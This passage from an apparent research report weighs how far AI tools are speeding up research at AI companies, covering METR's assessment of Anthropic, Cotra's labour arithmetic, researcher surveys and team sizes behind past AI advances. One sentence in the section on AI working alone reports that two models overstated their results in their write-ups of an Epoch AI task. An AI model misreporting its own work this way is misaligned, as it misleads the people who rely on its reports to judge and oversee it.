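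Both stages should also cover post-training, because reinforcement learning produced much of the recent improvement. Forethought suspects that the benefits of reinforcement learning also grow with scale, since a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before it can learn from its successes, and small models may never succeed. But no published study shows how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute, as the MIT curves do for pre-training. The final MIT runs took three days on eight graphics processors. A grid of runs up to 10^24 FLOP would need far more compute, so for now AI companies are best placed to run it.

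## How much AI is speeding up research inside AI companies

Recent progress at AI companies offers a rough test of whether labour can replace compute in research. In the past two years, AI tools have multiplied the work each of their researchers can do, much faster than the companies could have hired people or bought chips. If labour can replace compute, the companies' models should now be improving much faster than before. But if researchers mostly wait for experiments to finish, progress should be only a little faster, even if the researchers feel much more productive.

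To interpret this experiment, we need to know how much AI multiplies research labour and how much faster the models improve, both of which are hard to measure. The extra labour also uses hardware, since AI tools run on chips. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That would be $600,000 over 250 working days, though running its own models costs OpenAI less than the list price.

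### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August to October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees. They saw scores for unreleased models, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves. METR takes no payment for such work, although *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that METR accepts free use of the companies' models.

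Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. After October 2025, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might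 be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

The newer internal models are also above the old trend, which makes it less plausible that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with its Mythos model, and otherwise rose at the old rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that one could argue for a single jump based on the public models alone.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Taken literally, the 80% figure means AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

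Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative because, it said, the details could help other developers go faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the redactions included METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which is the evidence most directly relevant to the hardware question.

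Anthropic's estimate was only slightly lower. Its public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, though not yet a doubling. Brinsa reports that in a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2x and considered it more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators in that version. A doubling is therefore plausible, but the public data alone would also support a much smaller speed-up.

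### Cotra's calculation

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted report, asked how productive Anthropic's researchers would have to be to produce a doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards in four steps:

1. Overall progress, measured as growth in effective compute, is twice as fast as before. This assumes that faster growth in AECI scores means equally faster growth in effective compute, and that AI is responsible for nearly all of the increase.
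2. Software progress must then be 2 to 3 times as fast. Cotra assumes that training compute grows at its old rate, so software has to supply the entire increase. Cotra's first estimate was 2.5 to 3, which she widened because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
3. Research labour must be 4 to 9 times as productive. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 1. Research effort then rises with the square root of labour, so doubling it takes 4 times the labour and tripling it takes 9 times.
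4. The figure today must be higher, at perhaps 10 times. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the company needs more and more labour to keep up the new pace. This assumes that ideas get harder to find and that compute doesn't grow faster to compensate.

The second step depends on software's share of progress before the speed-up. If software supplied half of the progress, software progress has to become 3 times as fast for total progress to double. If it supplied 77%, as the calculation from Anthropic's disclosed training compute suggested, 2.3 times as fast is enough.

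Cotra gives no formula for the last step, but the research equation can illustrate it. Suppose φ is 0.5 and software is already 1.7 times as efficient as it would have been on the old trend. The same research effort then yields a percentage improvement about 1.3 times smaller than on that trend. Making up the difference takes 1.7 times the labour, which raises the range from 4–9 to roughly 7–15.

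Because the third step squares its input, an error in the measured speed-up becomes a much larger error in labour. The table applies the first three steps to other values in METR's range, with software supplying 56% of progress beforehand:

| Overall speed-up | Software speed-up | Labour multiplier |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 21 |

So the public evidence is compatible with researchers being 2 to 20 times as productive. Extra compute for experiments would also lower the estimated increase in labour. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but if experiment compute had risen to twice its old trend, the increase would be 2- to 4.5-fold instead of 4- to 9-fold.

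Cotra interprets the tenfold figure to mean that each researcher would get through ten days of thinking, reading and typing for every day that passed outside the company. She adds that Anthropic probably couldn't have sped up its research this much however many people it hired, because a team of ten doesn't do ten times as much valuable work per hour as one person. If she is right, a small company with good AI tools could outpace a much larger one without them, but only if it had enough chips to run the tools and the experiments.

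### What a doubling implies about compute

If the third step is repeated with an elasticity of about 0.71, similar to that of manufacturing, doubling research effort takes about 5 times the labour and tripling it takes about 22 times. With an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour would be enough for either.

If AI labour doubled Anthropic's overall rate of progress while compute stayed on its old trend, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute can't be close to zero. That would be evidence against Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, which implied that extra labour is useless without more near-frontier experiments.

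However, a doubling can't show whether the speed-up will continue. Ten times the labour raises research effort 3.2-fold if the elasticity is 1 and 2.4-fold if it is 0.71, and nobody can measure effort well enough to tell these apart. But at 0.71, adding labour could never raise effort more than about 6-fold, while at 1 there would be no limit. Cotra's title refers to AI research accelerating dramatically, and she warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This extrapolation requires a higher elasticity, or experiments that need less compute as software improves, as Davidson expects.

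### Whether Anthropic was catching up

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist responded to METR's report with a different explanation. Progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. After separating the developers, nostalgebraist found that this acceleration came mainly from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. Public scores show this later acceleration even without AECI or any internal models.

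Each company seems to have doubled its pace once. If coding agents had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. The simpler explanation, nostalgebraist argues, is that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning produced both accelerations and reached Anthropic a year later.

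Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of this argument. It compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted results it hadn't been fitted to. On three of four measures, the best was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning models improved about 2 to 3 times as fast. The fourth measure, based on machine-learning problems that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. A new training method can therefore double the pace of improvement in mathematics and programming without making researchers ten times as productive.

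METR partly agrees with this view in its published conclusions, since it thinks factors other than AI mattered a great deal in late 2025. But it thinks that in 2026 AI became the main reason progress stayed fast. Its reasons for thinking so are redacted, and the two explanations predict similar AECI scores.

Pre-training loss offers a partial test because, as Kaplan notes, it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a late start there can't explain a sudden fall in loss. Anthropic's unreleased model from November 2026 has a much lower loss than its predecessors, which suggests that something else has improved too. But this is only one model, and it was finished after METR's visit, so it can't explain the previous twelve months.

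OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times as fast since February 2026, but AI assistance isn't the only possible cause here either. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that the change coincided with a model called Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had reportedly failed to enlarge its pre-training runs during those two years. It could then have fixed the problem, applied the accumulated research and quickly scaled up on chips it already had, which would explain the faster fall even if AI hadn't sped up the researchers. gw doesn't claim to know this happened, but considers it the default explanation.

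It is also odd that OpenAI's acceleration hasn't shown up in the main capability indices. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output when answering. A model could then be much better than its predecessors at predicting text but gain less from long reasoning.

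A mixture of causes may best explain the faster progress at Anthropic. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump when Mythos appeared, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to learn to use Mythos raised the 1.63 to 1.69. On this reading, AI help made progress about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and has only recently doubled it. Of the 11 researchers METR quoted, dprkay counted two who named hiring, one of them as the biggest factor, and another who preferred a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted.

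Nostalgebraist's explanation seems to account well for the start of the acceleration but less well for its continuation. A good test would be whether other companies that adopted large-scale reinforcement learning early, and now use equally good coding agents, accelerate a second time.

### Greenblatt's lower estimate

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had reached a much lower figure seven months earlier. His *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimates that in early April AI made engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. It estimates that this made overall AI progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

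Greenblatt gives three reasons for the gap. Engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. The last two match the second and third steps of Cotra's calculation, which infers productivity from progress. The same steps can be run in the other direction, starting from Greenblatt's judgement about productivity. If all research labour were 1.6 times as productive, research effort would rise by a factor of 1.26, the square root of 1.6. Total progress would then be 1.16 to 1.21 times as fast, depending on the share that comes from better algorithms. Greenblatt and Cotra therefore barely disagree about how labour turns into progress.

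Estimates of the speedup depend heavily on what people mean by productivity. Greenblatt's figure of 1.6 is how many times faster someone would have to work without AI to be as well off as they are with it. Today's work might take 3 to 20 times as long without AI, but that range is too high as a measure of AI's value, because people have moved towards tasks that take little effort with AI, including some they wouldn't previously have thought worth doing.

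Company surveys have tended to report large productivity gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, in which the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. The question concerned projects they would have worked on anyway, which avoids part of Greenblatt's objection. Anthropic still suspected that the true gain was somewhat lower. METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey in May 2026 and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions inaccurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to define the productivity gain precisely and give its own view of it.

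By October, staff were saying in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra notes that this is close to her figure of 10, but METR considered the polls very loose evidence. In spring, staff had reported being 4 times as fast, while Greenblatt estimated 1.6 times. If they overstated their gains by the same ratio in October, the true figure would be about 5, and the forward calculation would give overall progress 1.7 to 1.95 times as fast. That is close to METR's estimate, but nobody knows whether the exaggeration stayed constant.

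In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2024, and by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. Anthropic says the 8-fold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's *Notes* summarises an argument by Thomas Kwa that, under standard economic assumptions, the 8-fold rise implies researchers were more than twice as productive. By the same forward calculation, exactly doubling researchers' productivity would make overall progress 1.25 to 1.33 times as fast.

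Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, used similar arithmetic in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026) to argue that AI help couldn't explain Mythos. He calculated that Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index. He thought a fluke or an unusually large increase in training compute was more likely than researchers suddenly working fast enough to triple the rate of progress. METR's finding about training compute weakens the compute explanation for the year as a whole, though a single model could still have used far more compute than the one before it.

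Greenblatt's April figure and METR's October figure could both be correct, because Anthropic's models improved a great deal in between. But the change was larger than Greenblatt expected. According to Mowshowitz, he had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

### What AI can do without people

All these estimates concern people working with AI. Tests of AI working alone give a better idea of which parts of research still depend on people.

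OpenAI reported in *The jagged frontier* that when its researchers gave agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, compared with 23% in March. Success rates by task ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the results are weak evidence about the work they kept for themselves.

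Epoch AI set two models a harder task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). They had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen, and could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. This test will be hard to repeat with later models because published methods end up in their training data.

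These results are compatible with a doubling at Anthropic. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". AI does well at carrying out ideas that people already have. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up but now try far more of them. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

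The weak-link argument therefore makes a tenfold gain in labour harder to believe. If people still choose the directions and judge the results at their old speed, a tenfold gain is possible only if those jobs used to take no more than about a tenth of their time. Researchers could avoid this limit by testing many mediocre ideas instead of thinking hard about a few, but that would use more experiment compute.

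Early signs suggest that AI can take over some of the judgement as well. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for a model from November 2025. The improvement between models is more informative than the 64% itself, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong.

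In another experiment at Anthropic, agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Their score was how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. If that happens often, agents will produce a long list of methods that work on small models, and the company will need large training runs to find out which are useful.

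## What AI researchers say limits them

Outsiders can infer what AI researchers are short of from spending, test scores and staffing, or they can ask the researchers. Most surveys ask only when advanced AI will arrive, but some have also asked what progress depends on, and two early ones asked about funding and about who would develop advanced AI first.

### Imagining a decade with less

In the most specific version of the question, AI Impacts asked how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with less of a particular input. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the wording and the median answers. AI Impacts contacted about 4,300 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 responded, though each saw only some of the questions.

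| Input | Imagined change | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|---:|
| Cheaper hardware | Costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |
| Training data | Half the effort goes into larger, more available datasets | 50% |
| Algorithms | Half as much progress | 50% |
| Funding | Half as much | 35% |
| Researchers | Half as much effort | 25% |

The ranking partly reflects the size of the cuts. By the end of the imagined period, hardware costs four times as much as it really did, while the number of researchers is only halved. The question about algorithms removes half of what research produces rather than half of an input, so anyone who thinks AI progress consists mostly of better algorithms would answer about 50% almost by definition.

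*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the next edition, which was run in late 2023 and had 2,778 respondents from six conferences and journals. In their answers, cheaper hardware again mattered most, but algorithms had fallen to the bottom of the ranking along with researcher effort. Grace and colleagues thought the factors scored closely enough to count against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver of progress. The 2025 journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, moves the question to an appendix and doesn't repeat that conclusion there. There is also a newer edition, and in July 2025 Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* that the 2024 results "should be out soon".

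The even spread roughly matches the measured trends, since software supplied a little over half of recent progress by one central estimate. But the sizes of the losses don't fit the effective-compute formula, in which halving the growth of compute and software together, on a logarithmic scale, would reduce progress by 50%. The 2022 median losses for hardware and algorithms alone add up to 110%.

Respondents may have assumed that the inputs depend on one another. If cheap hardware also helped researchers find better algorithms, slower hardware progress would have left them with fewer of those algorithms. In an older survey, reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), 51.2% of the experts expected unlimited computing resources to at least double the rate of progress, so almost half expected less than that. The two surveys suggest that losing compute would slow progress much more than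 gaining it would speed progress up.

The formula for research effort behaves this way when labour and compute are poor substitutes. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, cutting compute to a quarter lowers research effort by 60%, and unlimited compute doubles it. Halving the number of researchers lowers it by 33%, not far from the median answer of 25%. Such a close match must be partly luck, because the surveys had different respondents and asked about AI progress as a whole, and the fourfold gap in hardware costs would have opened only gradually. Still, it suggests that researchers' intuitions are closer to the sceptical side of the compute bottleneck debate than to Davidson's.

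It is unclear how much weight those intuitions deserve. Grace and colleagues found many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspect that some people misunderstood the question. An answer of 100% would mean that AI would have made no progress in ten years with, for example, half as many researchers. Wording also strongly affects the answers in these surveys. In 2023, the median date for AI that outperforms people at every task was 2047, but for AI that can do every occupation it was 2116.

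People working in industry, who know most about large training runs, were also less likely to answer. When Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents, industry workers were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents.

### Short of people or short of chips

In mid-2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, asked US AI researchers what their own projects lacked, a question they could answer without imagining a different decade. CSET published the results in 2023 as *The Main Resource is the Human*, a title that summarizes the main finding.

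Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) report in *Resource Democratization* that 90% of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. The 90% figure isn't very informative, since few people would call their own skills unimportant. Respondents' answers about what they would spend the extra money on first if the project's budget doubled are more useful. About half (52%) would hire researchers, programmers or engineers, about a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data.

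Respondents had also rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. A shortage of compute seems to have affected how they did their research more than whether they did it. In the previous two years, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they didn't have enough compute, although 43% had never rejected one for that reason.

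These answers appear to contradict the AI Impacts survey, which was under way at about the same time and in which researcher effort mattered least, but the questions were different. A single project can stall because it lacks one engineer with the right skills. If the whole field had half as many people, the remaining researchers could drop the least promising work and avoid some duplication, so progress would fall by less than half.

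CSET also asked what had driven AI progress in the past decade and what would drive it in the next. The table shows the share of respondents who strongly agreed that each factor had driven progress or would drive it.

| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---:|---:|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers | 32% | 35% |
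| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

The same group therefore gave a different answer for each meaning of "bottleneck". They said that compute had contributed most to past progress, that they would now spend more money on people, and that algorithms would matter most in future.

Measured trends suggest that respondents underestimated how much algorithms had contributed to past progress, at least for language models. Their expectation for the future looks more accurate so far, since it fits what Kaplan disclosed about Anthropic's recent models. Their high ranking of data also fits the later training experiments in which better text helped more than better model recipes.

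The survey is much weaker evidence about the companies building the most advanced AI. Fewer than 2% of the roughly 31,000 people on CSET's contact lists answered, and two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked at universities. Only 120 worked in industry, at firms of all sizes. Musser, the CSET report's lead author, argued in an opinion piece for The Hill that policy should serve "the AI field as a whole" and not just "a few important but anomalous language models". That view is sensible for research funding, but forecasts of advanced AI are mostly about those few models.

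Respondents who used more compute worried more about getting enough of it in future and more often made it their first spending priority. Whether they worked in academia or industry made less difference. Both groups reported similar numbers of GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on their most compute-intensive projects, although Gelles and colleagues note that the academics may have used slower chips. Academics were more likely to say that their compute needs had outgrown their access, but they weren't significantly more worried about having enough over the next decade.

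If researchers who use more compute worry more about a shortage, staff at leading companies may feel it most, even though their companies own the most chips. They use far more compute than anyone in the survey is likely to have had. An academic who can't afford a large experiment usually chooses a different question, which is harder for a company researcher whose job is to improve the largest models.

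In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of AI researchers. zohaibahd's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*, an article for TechSpot, reports that 76% of 475 researchers thought adding compute and data to current models was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. The question was only about scaling up the approaches of the time, so the result doesn't show how much compute researchers thought AGI would need, or how soon they expected it. Someone could have answered "very unlikely" while expecting AGI soon from a new training method, even one that needed more compute than any before it.

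### Interviews about automated research

Interviews cover fewer people than surveys, but the interviewer can explain a scenario properly and ask for reasons. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers imagined a company with AI workers that could do everything a human employee does at a computer, 30 times faster. The company had enough extra compute to run these workers without taking chips away from experiments. The researchers first estimated how much faster a real project of theirs, one that had lasted at least a month, would have gone with these workers. This is easier to imagine than a different history of the whole field.

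The researchers expected experiment compute to be a bottleneck, but thought AI workers could get around part of it in much the same ways Davidson lists. *Could advanced AI accelerate the pace of AI progress*, a forum version of the findings, gives an overall speed-up of 2 to 20 times and stresses how uncertain the researchers were.

That range includes both sides of the dispute, since an estimate of 2 is compatible with the 6-fold ceiling implied by the manufacturing figures and an estimate of 20 isn't. Forethought also published Davidson's argument, so the interviews may not be independent support for it.

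The opposite scenario is a company that keeps its researchers but loses most of its chips. Survey answers collected for *AI 2027* imply that algorithmic progress would be about half as fast with a fifth of the compute. The research equation gives a similar result, 57% of the original speed, if the elasticity is 1, labour and compute have equal weights, and λ is 0.7. If the elasticity were zero, the speed would fall to about a third of the original.

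Once AI does all the research, losing four-fifths of the chips is more damaging, because the company loses AI researchers as well as experiments. Both inputs fall to a fifth of their previous level, and at the same λ, progress slows to about a third of its previous speed regardless of the elasticity. So a researcher who says today that the company could cope with far fewer chips may be right, but that answer will become less reliable as AI does more of the research.

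In more recent interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 16 interviewees mentioned something that could limit progress towards AI that does research by itself. Of these, 11 mentioned compute and 5 mentioned data, though the counts don't show how many thought these limits decisive. Some regarded limited compute as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

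Both optimists and sceptics in those interviews distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Many said that AI lacked creativity. Two disagreed, saying that AI can already produce plenty of ideas but has difficulty telling good ones from bad. If AI learned to judge ideas well, it would waste fewer experiments on bad ones, and the same chips would produce more progress.

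Researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* also thought compute could slow automation, because AI agents need a lot of it, especially if they run their own experiments. Six participants expected significant automation from any system that could pass tests of writing and debugging experiments. Some descriptions of daily work suggested that such a system could take on half of a researcher's hours. If people did the other half at their old speed, research labour would at most double. Under Cotra's assumptions, a doubling would raise research effort by about 40%, which is useful but far from an explosion.

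The data don't yet show whose intuition is right. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review from September, says the evidence on a compute bottleneck is mixed and that there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes, such as waiting for long experiments, could hold research back. Researchers' opinions are useful on the question of slow processes because they regularly wait for experiments to finish.

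### Extra money and the likely winner

Surveys on the size of the decisive project are older and smaller. In 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference for researchers trying to build general AI. They asked when AI would reach several milestones, with and without a huge increase in funding. *AGI-09 Survey* (AI Impacts, 2014) notes that the increase was meant to be $100 billion, but some respondents saw $1 billion because of a typo. The extra funding moved the predicted dates by only a few years.

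*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports that the experts were sceptical of massive funding, especially if it went to relatively few approaches. Most also preferred combining several techniques to building AI around one. That was reasonable advice in 2009, when nobody knew which approach would work. A government that had put $100 billion into the most popular approach at the time would probably have chosen the wrong one.

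The experts' scepticism about money has held up less well. Once researchers had the transformer, companies concentrated enormous sums on it and made rapid progress. The value of concentrated funding evidently depends on whether someone has already found a method worth scaling up. The respondents also had a reason to doubt the value of huge projects, since many people at such a conference were pursuing their own approaches with little money.

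In January 2011, Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom polled participants at an Oxford conference on who would build the first human-level AI. They received 35 replies, a response rate of about 41%. Each respondent gave probabilities for industry, academia, the military or government, a small independent group or individual, an open-source project, and any other source.

In Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), participants rated industry, academia and the military most likely to succeed, with no statistically significant difference between the three. They generally rated small groups and open-source projects less likely. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that a large organisation was more likely to succeed than a small project. One participant thought the categories might merge, because government AI draws on industry and academia. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested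 that a state would presumably take over a breakthrough quickly if it looked strategically important.

They advised taking the results with "a large grain of salt", because the group was small and self-selected, and some participants had come together and probably shared views. Another problem is that the question asks what kind of organisation will employ the people who succeed, not how many people will do the decisive work. A respondent who expected three researchers at a large company to find the missing idea would have answered "industry", and so would one who expected the same company to need 10,000 engineers.

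## Team size in the history of AI advances

Records of past research can help answer the question the 2011 poll left open, because they show who had an idea and who turned it into a large working system.

### Whether small teams disrupt

The best-known study of team size, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, Nature, 2019), covers research in general. It analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014, and concluded that small teams tend to disrupt a field with new ideas, while large teams tend to develop ideas that are already popular.

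They measured disruption with citations. For any paper, F is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B is the number that cite it along with at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only its references:

disruption = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

A score of 1 means that later researchers cite the paper but not the work that came before it, and −1 means that they always cite both. If F is 60, B is 20 and R is 120, the score is 40/200, or 0.2.

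The 2017 preprint *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* found that solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper among the most cited 5%, but 72% more likely to write one among the most disruptive 5%. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when the researchers compared papers by the same scientist and controlled for their content. John Walsh, who studies innovation, suggested to The Conversation that this is because small teams risk less money and fewer careers when they take a chance.

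Critics object that the score depends on how many references a paper has. Suppose the paper above had cited many more earlier works. Another 300 later papers might then count towards R, and half of the 60 in F might move to B because they also cite one of the added works. The score would fall to −20/500, or −0.04, even though the paper's contribution is the same. Large teams do cite more references. After allowing for this, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, found that team size had very little effect, and that disruption rose with team size from eight authors upwards. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that their critics had counted only five years of citations. When they counted ten years or more, small teams again scored higher, because their work takes longer to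 attract attention.

The argument resumed in October 2026. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, compared each paper with one of its references at a time and averaged the results. The new score averaged 0.19 for solo authors and 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and it identified prize-winning papers far better than the original score did. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, replied that the new score makes almost every major paper look disruptive. It classed as disruptive 106 of the 107 Nobel-winning papers that the original score had classed as developing earlier work. One of these 106 papers reported making an unusual state of matter in sodium, soon after another team had made it in rubidium.

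That is a good objection to the new score, but it doesn't fully restore the old conclusion. Lin, Yang and Wu also show that, among papers with the same number of references, large teams more often produce work that strongly develops earlier research. This supports the claim about large teams better than the claim about small ones. Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues report in *Revolutionary discoveries and the disruption index* (2026) that no version of the score is generally accepted. They plan to ask immunologists which papers were revolutionary and compare the answers with the scores.

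The original pattern may not apply to AI. Computing and engineering were the only consistent exceptions to it, and the data on papers covered journals, while computer scientists publish mainly at conferences. The papers that introduced AlexNet, the transformer and GPT-3 all appeared at NeurIPS, a conference.

### From idea to large system

AI's main advances therefore have to be traced one by one.

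| System | Organisation | Named authors | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AlexNet, 2012 | University of Toronto | 3 | about 5 × 10^17 |
| Transformer, 2017 | Google | 8 | 2.3 × 10^19 |
| GPT-1, 2018 | OpenAI | 4 | 8.3 × 10^19 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | OpenAI | 31 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | OpenAI | 23 core contributors in one of its teams | about 2 × 10^25 |

AlexNet, an image-recognition network, led much of the field to adopt neural networks. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained it in under a week on two gaming graphics cards. Google bought their company the following year, and large companies soon trained much bigger networks of the same kind.

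The transformer also came from a small group, though one inside a large company. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) credits Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing to replace recurrent networks with self-attention, Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin with building the first models, and Noam Shazeer with proposing several of the central components. Training the largest model took 3.5 days on eight chips, but developing the architecture took more compute than that because Niki Parmar tested "countless model variants". Attention mechanisms already existed, but other researchers had nearly always combined them with recurrent networks.

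OpenAI did much of the scaling up of language models. It trained GPT-1 for a month on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Two years later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) described GPT-3's training as "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the method behind GPT-2. Six of the paper's 31 authors optimised the computing clusters. A participant in a workshop on GPT-3, quoted in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), compared the work to particle accelerator experiments, which need many people with different skills.

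From GPT-1 to GPT-3, the number of authors rose 8-fold and training compute rose nearly 3,800-fold, so training compute per author rose almost 500-fold. GPT-4 needed more people and more compute. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits 23 core contributors for reinforcement learning and alignment alone. By 2026, even Google's smaller open models had long credits. The alphabetical list in *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has more than 80 names by the letter H.

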